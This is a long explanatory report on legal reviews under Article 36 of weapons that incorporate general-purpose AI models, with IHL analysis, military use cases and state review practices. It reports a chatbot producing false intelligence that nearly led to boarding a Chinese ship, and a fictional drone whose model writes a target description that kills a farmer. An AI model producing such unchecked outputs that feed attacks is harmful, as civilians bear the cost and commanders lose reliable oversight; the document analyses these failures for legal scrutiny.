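# Legal Reviews of Weapons Built on General-Purpose AI Models

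## What a weapons review is and what a general-purpose model is

A weapons review is a state's legal check of whether its forces could lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare, made before the weapon reaches them. The relevant law is mainly international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits the conduct of war and consists chiefly of the Geneva Conventions, their protocols and customary rules. Reviewers have mostly dealt with weapons such as bullets, mines and missiles, whose makers decide what they do and whose effects testers can measure on a range. Armed forces are now putting general-purpose models into military systems. These large AI models, also called foundation models, are trained by a company on broad data and then adapted by customers to many tasks. The company has usually also trained the model to refuse requests that it judges harmful when they come from ordinary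 users. Whether a weapons review can assess a weapon whose behaviour comes partly from such a model depends on what the law requires a reviewer to establish and how much anyone can establish about the model.

### The duty in Article 36

The duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties. In the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", a state must determine whether its use "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that binds that state. The idea is older than the treaty. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which renounced small exploding projectiles, states reserved the right to agree on limits for future armaments, and Sweden and the United States had formal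 review procedures by 1974.

Article 36 does not specify how to carry out a review, and only a minority of the parties are known to conduct them. The usual starting point is Lawand's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, published it to help states set up procedures. Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) goes through the same elements of a review with AI in mind.

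**Study, development, acquisition or adoption** covers a weapon's life from first concept to entry into service. Buchan thinks a review at the study stage can be lighter than one at development or purchase. For commercial AI, the important word is "acquisition". A state buying a weapon must conduct its own review, and Lawand insists that it cannot rely on the seller's or another state's opinion of the weapon's legality. It should get the relevant data from the seller before it signs. Article 36 places no duty on the seller, because it binds states and not companies. Buchan argues that when a state develops surveillance software for its police, the duty to review begins once the state sees a military application. By the same reasoning, a model that a defence ministry licenses for office correspondence stays outside Article 36 until somebody proposes a military use for it. By then, the model's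 basic training will have long finished without the reviewer's involvement.

The Protocol does not define "weapon", "means of warfare" or "method of warfare". On the common reading that Buchan reports, a weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Many states extend the term to the whole weapon system. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, hold that the review of a missile should cover a targeting sensor installed in it. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is the settled way a force uses weapons or means, such as high-altitude bombing. "New" means new to the state, so it covers an old design that a country buys for the first time, and it also covers an existing weapon after a change to its function. Lawyers disagree about which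 category software that only advises people belongs in.

The phrase "in some or all circumstances" lets a reviewer do more than approve or reject a weapon. If the weapon would be unlawful in every circumstance, the state must give it up. If it would be unlawful only in some, the reviewer can demand a redesign or approve it conditionally, under stated limits. Lawand wants those limits written into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures, where soldiers will see them. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon, which a reviewer could approve for use against structures and empty vehicles but not against people.

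The phrase "normal or expected use" comes from the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol. It means the reviewer doesn't have to consider every possible abuse, since a soldier can misuse almost any weapon. It also ties the review to a purpose, and Lawand concludes that the same weapon may pass for one use and fail for another. An artillery shell's purpose is hardly in doubt, but nobody designs a general-purpose model for one use, so its expected use in a weapon is whatever the armed force writes down. A description such as "supports mission planning" gives the reviewer almost nothing to test against.

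### The reviewer's steps

Lawand and Buchan describe the same order of work. The reviewer first settles whether the duty applies by deciding whether the item is a weapon, means or method and whether it is new. The reviewer then looks for a specific ban in customary law and the treaties the state has joined. Such bans cover poison, biological and chemical weapons, expanding bullets, fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and lasers designed to blind. Parties to the 1997 mine-ban convention have also given up anti-personnel landmines. This step is usually quick for an AI weapon because nearly all the bans concern what a munition does to a body, and software rarely alters that. Landmines are the exception. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) counts mines that go off on contact as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because no human decides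 whom they hit.

If no specific ban applies, the reviewer turns to the general rules, two of which mainly concern the warhead. The first forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. It protects combatants and requires the reviewer to weigh the expected wounds against the military purpose. The second forbids methods or means of warfare that are intended or expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment. It binds the Protocol's parties, but the ICRC's study of customary law records the United States as a persistent objector to the customary version.

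Software matters far more to the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A weapon falls under it if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective, or if nobody can limit its effects as IHL requires. For an autonomous weapon, according to the ICRC, compliance depends on

- whether the description of the target that the machine carries matches the legal definition of a military objective,
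- how accurately the sensor picks up what that description refers to,
- how reliably the software triggers a strike on that information,
- and how accurately the strike itself lands.

The ICRC goes further. Its paper says that using a system whose workings prevent the user from understanding, predicting or explaining its output is equivalent to blind firing and therefore unlawful. That is a demanding reading, because the rule itself concerns directing a weapon and limiting its effects, and explanation is a further requirement. The paper's comparison with precision-guided munitions suggests that users need to understand a system well enough to foresee how it might fail. A commander who knows that a bomb follows a laser, for example, also knows that smoke may defeat it. Buchan, who is more cautious, argues that good test results without a technical explanation may reflect luck, so the engineers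 must satisfy the reviewer. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to impose strict limits or ultimately refuse approval.

The last item on Lawand's list is the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899. Where treaties are silent, it leaves people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The guide treats it as a separate test, which a weapon can fail even if no other rule covers it. Buchan argues that state practice supports the clause only as an aid to interpreting other rules, and he cites a 2015 American statement that it does not prohibit any particular weapon. In 1996 the International Court of Justice affirmed that the clause still applies and praised it as a way of dealing with fast-moving military technology, but that does not settle how it applies. On the guide's reading, a reviewer could reject an AI weapon that selects human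 targets accurately, on the ground that no machine should select them, while on Buchan's the reviewer would need some other rule to reject it.

To answer these questions, the reviewer needs a technical description of the weapon, its failure rates, the area it affects, and medical and environmental data. Lawand recommends that the reviewing authority have the power to order tests. An unfavourable finding should stop the purchase. According to the rapporteur of the committee that drafted the article, cited in a 2019 post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy blog, a state's determination does not bind anyone internationally. Other governments can therefore still call the weapon unlawful after a favourable finding.

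### Weapons law and targeting law

The rules in those steps mostly belong to weapons law, which settles whether a weapon is lawful at all. Targeting law governs how a force may use any weapon in a given attack. It has three main principles:

- Distinction: attackers must direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they must not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
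- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify the target and to keep civilian harm to a minimum, including calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

All three depend on circumstances. Buchan borrows the example of a soldier who fires into dense woodland because she hears rustling. The attack is probably indiscriminate if that is all she knows, but probably not if she is crossing enemy territory and intelligence reports have warned of an attack from those trees. The rifle is the same in both cases, so a reviewer examining it could not have told them apart. This is why reviewers have traditionally applied weapons law in an office, while commanders apply targeting law in the field.

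The division was never complete. Lawand gives the example of a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which would be hard to use lawfully against targets among civilians. The reviewer can foresee this and should attach a condition. Reviewers have much more of this kind to foresee with machines that select their own targets. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention after somebody activates it. The weapon compares what its sensors pick up with a "target profile", a generalised description such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of vehicle. It need not involve AI. The ICRC notes elsewhere that air-defence systems, which generally run on simple rules, can be autonomous weapons.

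The person who activates such a weapon does not choose the particular target, or the exact time and place of the strike. The legal judgement therefore has to come at activation and cover every strike that might follow. Whether a commander can make that judgement depends on facts about the machine, such as how closely its target profile follows the legal category, how its sensor performs in fog, how long it stays active, and over how large an area. A reviewer can examine facts like these that a commander in the field usually cannot.

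Whether a target remains lawful to attack after a weapon is activated depends partly on the kind of target. An enemy radar is a military objective by nature and will still be one an hour later. A house or a bridge becomes one only through its use or circumstances, which may change within that hour. It is harder still to judge whether a person may be attacked. The ICRC describes a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands, and another who is lifting a weapon to fire. The two movements may produce similar sensor readings, but attacking the first soldier would be a serious violation.

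A weapons review has to consider targeting law, because Article 36 also covers methods of warfare and requires the reviewer to identify circumstances in which use would be unlawful. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction regulates uses of weapons rather than weapons themselves, and so cannot support a blanket prohibition of existing or near-future autonomous weapons. That argument has force, but only against a blanket ban. *Targeting Law*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on autonomous weapons, describes the effect of autonomy as procedural, changing how an attacker assesses a target's status, which precautions are due, and who is responsible for each.

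The machine has no legal duties, so the reviewer has to find out whether the people who use it could meet theirs. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can turn those results into a checklist that tells commanders when to deploy it. The division of labour between reviewer and commander still works here, but only because somebody could measure how the machine behaves and identify where its behaviour gets worse.

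### How developers make a general-purpose model

The best-known general-purpose models are language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable values called parameters, often many billions of them. Building one takes several stages, which different organisations may carry out.

The developer begins with broad training, collecting an enormous quantity of text, often with images, and cutting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model produces a probability for every token that could come next, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. In symbols, it minimises the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole collection. Whatever the model can do with grammar or information about tanks comes from getting better at this prediction, on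 material that may include field manuals, novels and internet arguments, and not from rules that anyone wrote in.

At this point the model continues text rather than following instructions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, teaches it to follow them. The developer trains the model on many instructions paired with good answers. Often people or other models then score its answers, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A customer can fine-tune the model again on its own material, such as an army's formats for orders. This either changes the existing parameters or adds a small set of new ones that work only with the existing ones, so an inspector cannot take out the military part and examine it alone.

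Civilian safety training is fine-tuning that uses examples and scores to teach a model to decline or soften its response to requests the developer judges harmful to ordinary users, such as a request for help building a bomb. A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what it is asked, either openly or by answering evasively. The training creates this tendency in the model's parameters, so there is no list of forbidden topics that an engineer could read or edit. Testing is needed to find out how the tendency affects the model's behavior inside a weapon.

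Engineers put ordinary software around the finished model. It typically includes standing instructions that precede every request, tools the model may call on (a map database, a route planner), filters that check inputs and outputs, and a setting for how random the choice of each token is. The configuration is the exact combination of model version, instructions, tools, filters and hardware. Rewriting a paragraph of the standing instructions can change how the system behaves without changing any of the model's parameters.

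A single-purpose target recogniser is much narrower than a general-purpose model. Engineers gather pictures, label each one as showing a tank, a lorry or neither, and train a network to give a score for each label. They hold some labelled pictures back and use them to count misses and false alarms, separately for day, night, rain and snow if they have the pictures. A reviewer can use these figures to estimate how often the recogniser will make mistakes in use. If it wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in a thousand, and 5,000 civilian vehicles come into its camera's view in a day, it will make about five wrong matches a day. The reviewer can then ask what safeguards apply between a match and a strike.

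Recognisers are not transparent either, and they can fail on whatever their training pictures left out. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, from a symposium of the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, describes a scenario in which an enemy lays tyres on its tanks and the sensors no longer recognise them as military objectives. But a recogniser has few possible outputs, all known beforehand, so its errors are easy to define and count. A language model accepts any text and can return any text. It has no error rate until somebody specifies the task, the configuration and the standard for a correct answer, and even then the test cases cover only a small fraction of what a user might type.

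So it makes little sense to review "the AI" in a weapon as if it were one component. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Stop Saying "AI"* about military systems in general, which range from vision models that pick out vehicles in sensor feeds to language models that draft reports. They argue that a critique of one type will not always apply to another. Likewise, a vision model's excellent test scores are no evidence about a language model used alongside it.

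### A fictional patrol drone

Suppose an army wants a small drone to watch a stretch of river and attack enemy vehicles that try to cross. The drone is ordinary and carries a conventional explosive munition. Its camera feeds a single-purpose recogniser with a dozen labels, among them tank, bridging vehicle, lorry and bus. The army has years of test results for the recogniser from an earlier drone.

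The new part is a commercial general-purpose model that a contractor has fine-tuned on military orders. It turns an officer's typed order into a patrol route and schedule (tasking). It translates the officer's account of the enemy into a target description, meaning a set of recogniser labels with conditions such as place, direction and time of day. It also writes a new plan when wind, jamming or a lost drone disrupts the old one (replanning). The recogniser looks for whatever matches the current description. Normally an operator confirms each strike, but the army also wants the drone to be able to attack without confirmation when the radio link fails, and in that mode it is an autonomous weapon.

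The early steps of the review are straightforward. The drone is a weapon, it is new to this army, no specific ban applies to its munition, and the explosive raises no unusual question about wounds or the environment. The reviewer then asks whether soldiers can direct the drone at military objectives, and examines the recogniser tests.

Now suppose an officer types that the enemy is bringing up bridging equipment on civilian lorries, and orders the drone to stop it. The model describes the target as anything labelled "lorry" that is within 500 metres of the river and moving towards the bank. The link then fails. A farmer drives down to the water to fill a tank for his cattle, the recogniser correctly identifies his vehicle as a lorry, and the drone attacks it. The figures in the recogniser's file are still accurate. The mistake was in the model's description of the target, which was written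 after the reviewer read that file.

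## Which military uses of general-purpose models must be reviewed

In the river example, the general-purpose model is one step away from the strike, because it writes the description that the recogniser then matches. Most models that armed forces use today are much further from a strike, and many do little more than summarise documents. Article 36 covers some of these uses but not others, so a reviewer has to know what a model does before deciding whether the law requires a review. Most of the detailed public evidence comes from the United States, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not bind it and it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

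### From the office to the drone

Officials confirm office work more freely than any other use. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff access to commercial models. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quotes a deputy under secretary who said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, cites another official for that higher count. The two numbers are hard to reconcile, but on either count the portal is ordinary office software. Officials have used it to draft reports to Congress, according to Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. Staff have also used it to build about 100,000 agents, which carry out tasks in several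 steps with little supervision.

Similar models are now going onto classified networks, where officials disclose much less. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection and Oracle. The news site MeriTalk reported that their technology will run on networks for secret information and for highly restricted classified data. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to the defence secretary in July that the department had given virtually no details of the contracts. The public therefore does not know what soldiers will ask the models to do, and a weapons review depends on that use.

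The fullest account of a general-purpose model in intelligence analysis rests on anonymous sources. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report went round the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the sequence of events according to CNN's sources. An analyst in Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source material with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the standard intelligence report format. Aircraft were in the air and armed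 personnel were preparing to board when officials rechecked the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. The reformatting may have done as much harm as the original error, because it made the chatbot's guess look like a normal intelligence product.

Anthropic reported the best documented foreign case. It said in September, as Schuler also relates, that it had disrupted an Iran-linked actor who used its Claude models to build software for tracking US naval forces from public information. The material included ship and aircraft identifiers and queries for satellite images. The link to Iran does not establish that the user belonged to an armed force, but collecting the positions of warships is clearly preparation for targeting them.

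Commercial military products also put a language interface on top of older kinds of AI. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a system sold by the data company Palantir. Its specialised vision models track vehicles and structures, other models search text for hostile actors and locations, and the user can question the whole system in plain English. The description comes from Palantir, and Wood and colleagues warn that journalists tend to repeat the firm's marketing. If the description is accurate, a reviewer would struggle to tell where the analysis stops and the language model's summary begins.

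The firmest evidence on the use of general-purpose models for planning is the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy for speeding up its use of AI. The strategy includes battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps by which a force finds a target and strikes it. It states what the Pentagon intends and does not show that a general-purpose model has drawn up any particular operation.

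Militaries certainly use AI to recommend targets, though the role of general-purpose models is less clear. The leading American system is Maven. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) recount in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that Maven began as a tool for analysing video and that operators turned it to targeting by experimenting with it. More than 100,000 personnel now use its successor, the Maven Smart System, according to an official whom Harper cites. In February 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General completed an evaluation of how the agency responsible for maps and satellite imagery had integrated Maven, but the report is classified.

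The evidence that general-purpose models are in use is weakest for drones, perhaps because small models are enough. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, point out that Ukraine fields models that run on modest hardware and have millions of parameters, about a thousand times fewer than the smallest large language models. They also describe *Zhousidun*, a dataset of Chinese origin built to train a detector to find radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. These are single-purpose recognisers like the one in the river drone. They are fully weapons components, so a model's size is evidently no guide to whether it needs a review.

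### What the senators allege

In September 2026 three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations of reported AI failures in military and intelligence operations. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) summarises their letter to the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence. The senators cite public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. They also cite an interdiction that commanders called off after intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific turned out to contain a possible "hallucination", a fluent but false output. This appears to be the incident involving the Chinese ship. The senators also allege that targeting platforms have "repeatedly generated spurious outputs". They want inspectors general to have unrestricted access, to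 find out whether other failures have gone undisclosed, and to make more of their findings public.

The letter shows that senior legislators take the reports seriously, but IANS notes that the senators' material does not independently establish either failure. Even if the Minab report is right, a general-purpose model may not have been involved, because outdated map data can cause the same error in software that doesn't use AI.

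The senators also accuse the department of harassing an American AI vendor that was reluctant to let its products be used in fully autonomous attacks. If that is accurate, the two disagreed over whether at least one general-purpose model should be allowed in such attacks, but their disagreement is not evidence that such a weapon was fielded.

### Weapon systems and means of warfare

Two tests drawn from state practice and scholarship decide most of these cases under Article 36. In a 2017 paper for a UN group of experts, the Netherlands and Switzerland treated a component as part of the weapon system if it is an "integral element" of the weapon. Buchan reads this test as covering sensors and software that are critical to enabling an attack.

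Buchan's example is Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system. It identifies incoming missiles and mortar rounds, predicts whether they will hit a populated area, and works out when an interception would be safe given the falling debris. It then makes the final decision to engage and corrects the interceptor's course in flight. Buchan regards all of this as one weapon system because the steps form an unbroken chain from identifying the target to engaging it. It would therefore make little sense to review the interceptor without the software that launches it.

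The river drone meets the same test, though less obviously, because an officer is at the start of the chain and, while the radio link holds, an operator is near the end. But the recogniser cannot look for a target until the model supplies a description, so the model is critical to every attack the drone makes. If the same army also uses the model to write the unit's leave roster, that use falls outside the review because it plays no part in any attack.

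A system that is not integral to a weapon may still be a means of warfare. The test, which Buchan takes from a 2003 article by Justin McClelland, is whether the system has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force" to which it belongs. For surveillance software, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute made this test easier to apply by asking whether the system collects and processes information that a force uses in targeting.

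Lavender and Gospel, which Israel used in Gaza after October 2023, illustrate the test. According to press reports, Lavender combines data to mark people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. Human analysts check the suggestions, senior intelligence officers decide whom to target, and other staff then decide when, where and with what to attack. Gospel does something similar for buildings and other structures. Israel often paired Lavender with a third system, Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes. Unlike in Iron Dome's unbroken chain, people intervene at several points. Buchan nonetheless classifies all three systems as means of warfare, because they help operators find the enemy and so directly affect what Israel's forces can attack.

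A system keeps this classification even if a person takes the final decision. That seems right, because the definition concerns what the equipment contributes to the force's power to attack, and a list of several thousand names contributes a great deal whoever approves it. How closely that person examines each name affects whether the attacks are lawful, and is covered in the later discussion of human control. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of an Article 36 review, and that the problem is how the force uses them, at great speed and volume. Classifying a system as a means of warfare brings it to a reviewer but does not guarantee that the reviewer will consider the volume of its use.

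Buchan's exclusions are less convincing. He says that decision-support systems that map terrain, or that help aircraft and ships navigate, are not means of warfare. This is reasonable for a map on its own, but the allegation about Minab is that bad geographical data misdirected a strike. Once a targeting platform draws on a map, the force is using that information in targeting, so the map must be reviewed under the Stockholm researchers' question. The same applies to a general-purpose model that plans routes. Choosing roads for a supply convoy is navigation, but choosing the stretch of river where an armed drone will hunt determines whom it can attack.

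A third route into review is Klonowska's suggestion, reported by Buchan, that decision-support systems are at least methods of warfare, even if they are not means of warfare. This fits an army that routinely uses machine-generated target lists but, going by CNN's account, not the analyst who used a chatbot, because one person's improvisation is not a settled practice.

American practice is narrower. Pentagon policy requires legal review when the department acquires weapons or weapon systems, but not for means and methods of warfare generally. The definition of a weapon system therefore determines whether a review happens in the United States, whereas in most other states anything outside the definition will probably need review as a means of warfare anyway. A 1979 Army regulation, which Buchan quotes, limited a weapon system to the weapon and those components with a "direct injuring or damaging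 effect on individuals or property". Read literally, this excludes a model that writes target descriptions, since text injures nobody. The integral-element test would include it.

The two approaches agree about office software and diverge most over target recommendation:

| Use of the model | Article 36, following Buchan | US practice |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting reports and other office work | No review | No review |
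| Intelligence analysis | Review if the force uses the results in targeting | No review |
| Planning | Review if the plan helps settle what to attack; none for navigation alone | No review, unless the software is part of a weapon system |
| Target recommendation | Review as a means of warfare | No review, unless the software is part of a weapon system |
| Control of an armed drone | Review as part of the weapon system | Review of the drone; coverage of the model depends on the definition of "weapon system" |

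"No review" in the last column means only that the policy on weapons does not require one. Lawyers may still advise on targeting, and other Pentagon rules on AI apply. But before the system entered service, nobody would have to determine whether its expected use could be lawful.

### What exactly the reviewer approves

With a missile, it hardly matters whether the review covers the design, the delivered product or the weapon in use, because they are nearly the same thing. They can differ when a weapon is built on a general-purpose model, since the same model might draft budgets and propose targets. The reviewer therefore has to decide whether to examine the model, the configuration or the weapon.

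A general-purpose model on its own is a poor subject for an Article 36 review. The reviewer must determine whether the use of a weapon would be prohibited, and a model has no normal or expected use to judge. A finding that it was "lawful in some circumstances" would be true of almost any object. Reviewing the model could still save effort, since one thorough examination could serve for every weapon that uses it. Gupta and Reddie supply a more principled reason by defining the weaponisation of AI partly by "objective immediate capability", so that a system able to design new pathogens counts as a weaponised capability whatever its developer intended. Capability is a sensible measure for export controls and disclosure rules, which they have in mind. It works badly as a trigger for Article 36, partly because their definition also covers systems that create an asymmetric advantage in conflict,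 including good logistics software.

The name of the underlying model is not enough to identify what a reviewer would be approving. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which Anthropic published in November 2026, announced two products that use the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, whereas organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. Suppose an army builds software that defends its networks and can also, on command, break into an attacker's server and disable it. Buchan would require a review of this software because it pursues the enemy on the enemy's own networks. If the army tested it with Fable, the safeguards might stop it halfway through a counter-attack. With Mythos the same command might go through, possibly against the wrong server. Trials with one version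 would therefore not show the reviewer how the other behaves.

An army might use Fable in one weapon and Mythos in another and wrongly assume from the different names that they are independent. Because both products are built on the same model, they could share a weakness, such as a tendency to misread a certain kind of map reference. The reviewer needs to know what the two products have in common and how they differ, and can't learn either from the brand names.

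A portal that offers several models creates the same difficulty. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the two models were added to GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026. An instruction to prepare a plan "with GenAI.mil" therefore now permits the use of three companies' models. This is harmless for a budget, but for anything that helps choose targets, it leaves unspecified which system produced the output, and past tests of one model would provide little evidence about a plan written by another.

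A review needs to cover both the weapon and the model's configuration. Article 36 refers to a weapon, means or method, so the state must judge one of these in its expected use. Engineers can test the configuration, but it can't be the legal object by itself, because the same configuration could be innocuous in a planning office and dangerous when it feeds a recogniser on an armed drone. For the river drone, the reviewer would approve the drone for stated uses, and the approval would list the munition, the recogniser and every part of the model's configuration. Without that list, nobody could tell if any of these later changed. Whether such a change makes the weapon legally new is a separate question.

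Even an exact list of a system's parts is not enough if its use changes. Assaad and Dorsey call what happened to Maven "intention creep", and argue that a system approved for one function may fall outside its original assessment when operators find another. General-purpose models are unusually prone to this because users can give them a new function just by making a new request. Nobody has to buy, build or modify anything, so nothing happens that would usually prompt a review. An army can partly address this by restricting what the system accepts. A planning tool that can't pass coordinates to a weapon is much easier to keep within its approval than one whose users have only agreed not to pass them.

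### Whether this would swamp reviewers

A ministry lawyer could fairly object that this is unworkable, because if every planning tool might bear on an attack, reviewing them all would leave lawyers no time for missiles. No office could write a legal opinion on each of 100,000 agents, and military AI oversight is already short of people. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. It found that the Pentagon office that has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Those staff do not review weapons, but the vacancies give little reason to think that spare experts are available.

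Applying the tests as they stand removes much of the objection. The definition of a means of warfare requires a direct impact on the capacity to attack, which most agents don't have. A form can sort them by recording whether the output names, describes, locates or ranks something to attack, or helps fix the time or the weapon. An agent that produces leave rosters would not qualify, nor would one that schedules fuel deliveries, although fuel does eventually make attacks possible. If one agent in a thousand qualified, the 100,000 would produce a hundred cases, and a reviewer could take many of those together because they would be near copies. Human checks between the output and the strike should affect how deep the review goes, but not whether there is one, or systems like Lavender would escape review.

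Testing the configuration separately from the weapon saves further work. If five planning tools run the same model version with the same filters, one set of test results can support all five reviews. Each reviewer would still have to examine the particular use, but would not need to retest how the model handles ambiguous place names.

The harder part of the objection is that sorting works only if somebody knows what the tools are doing. CNN reports that adoption across the US military and intelligence agencies is decentralised, with different systems and safety procedures and no single standard for verifying what AI produces. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the bill would direct the defence secretary to create new reporting requirements for commercial frontier models already in use, along with voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.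 Reviewers could use a register built from those reports to see which commands have a chatbot, but it would probably not have caught the analyst with the ship's manifest, whose use of the tool was ordinary analysis until aircraft took off because of the answer.

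## How states review weapons now

More than 170 states are party to Additional Protocol I, and a 2019 count found fewer than 20 states known to conduct weapons reviews. The two figures don't give a compliance rate, because lists of reviewing states usually include the United States, which never ratified the Protocol. A state may also review its weapons without disclosing it, or publish a procedure that it rarely follows. The 2019 count predates nearly all military use of general-purpose models.

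Even allowing for all this, most parties probably have no standing review procedure. This gap may have had little practical effect for a country that bought rifles and shells from a large supplier, since the supplier's government had often reviewed them already and the shells behaved the same way everywhere. Lawand's guide rejects that reasoning even for shells. The reasoning is much weaker for a weapon that contains a general-purpose model, because the buyer writes the standing instructions, connects the maps and decides what the weapon is for, and nobody in the supplier's country will have reviewed that configuration.

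### Whether states outside the Protocol must review

Several states where well-known autonomous or nearly autonomous weapons are made are not parties to the Protocol. Israel produced the Harpy, a drone that by the early 1990s could find and destroy radar emitters. A Turkish firm makes the Kargu-2, which some analysts believe attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to its operators, though the manufacturer disputes this. The American firm AeroVironment makes the Switchblade. India, Pakistan and Iran are not parties either. Article 36 does not bind any of these states as a treaty rule, so they have a legal duty to review weapons only if that duty comes from another source.

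Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, is one possible source of a duty to review weapons. A customary rule needs a general practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it. The evidence for such a rule on weapons reviews is thin. Fewer than 20 states are known to conduct them, and the most important of these outside Additional Protocol I, the United States, describes its reviews as policy. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law has a long chapter of rules on weapons, none of which requires a review.

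Supporters of a customary duty can point to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 the participants, including the United States and Israel, endorsed guiding principles, one of which repeats Article 36 almost word for word. But that principle begins "in accordance with States' obligations under international law", so a government that believes it has no duty to review weapons could endorse it without changing its view.

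The other candidate is Common Article 1, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions. Practically every state is party to them, and the article commits each one to "respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions in all circumstances. The argument is that a state can't ensure that its forces will respect the law if it gives them weapons without checking whether they can use them lawfully. Lawand's guide makes the similar point that a state that may not use illegal weapons has to know which of its weapons are illegal.

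This is sensible, but it does not create the same duty as Article 36. Common Article 1 refers to the Conventions themselves, which mostly protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands, while most rules on weapons and targeting are in the Protocol, older treaties and custom. Common Article 1 also does not specify when a state must check a weapon, or cover weapons still under study. The Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, takes a middle position. It says every state must ensure that the cyber weapons it acquires or uses comply with the law of war, but it bases the more specific duty to conduct a review on Article 36.

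For a general-purpose model, the difference is mainly in timing and proof. A state bound only by the broader duty could field the river drone after an informal conversation with a lawyer, and would breach the law only if using the drone turned out to be unlawful. A party to the Protocol would already be in breach if it had not determined whether that use would be lawful, even if the drone never hit the wrong target.

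### The United Kingdom, Australia, Sweden and Israel

Governments that publish anything about their reviews publish the procedure. In the United Kingdom, military lawyers from the three services conduct the reviews at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the defence ministry's think tank, in stages as a project moves from concept towards purchase. According to the 2004 British manual on the law of armed conflict, reviewers also try to take account of likely developments in the law, which is unusual. This is prudent because an aircraft or missile may stay in service for decades. It could matter for AI weapons too, because a British reviewer who expected new treaty rules on autonomous weapons would have a reason to raise them before they existed.

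Australia described its procedure to the UN talks in 2018. Lawyers in the defence department follow much the same steps as Lawand recommends. A second Australian paper, in 2019, placed the legal review inside a larger "system of control" that also includes training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures. This helps with autonomous weapons because a reviewer can rely on a limit in the rules of engagement, provided the limit will be in force when the weapon is used. The risk is that the people responsible for each part of the system may come to rely on others to catch mistakes. Australia has also committed to reviewing weapons throughout their lives, which matters when a model changes.

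Sweden assigns weapons reviews to a committee instead of a legal office. Members of its delegation for reviewing arms projects have legal, military, technical and medical knowledge, and the doctors are included because reviewers worried about wounds. The authority responsible for a project must submit it to the delegation. If the delegation objects, it can press the authority to change the design, look for an alternative or limit how forces may use the weapon. The authority can appeal to the government. A standing committee like this is better placed than a lone lawyer to question an engineer's account of a language model, provided that one of its technical members knows the subject.

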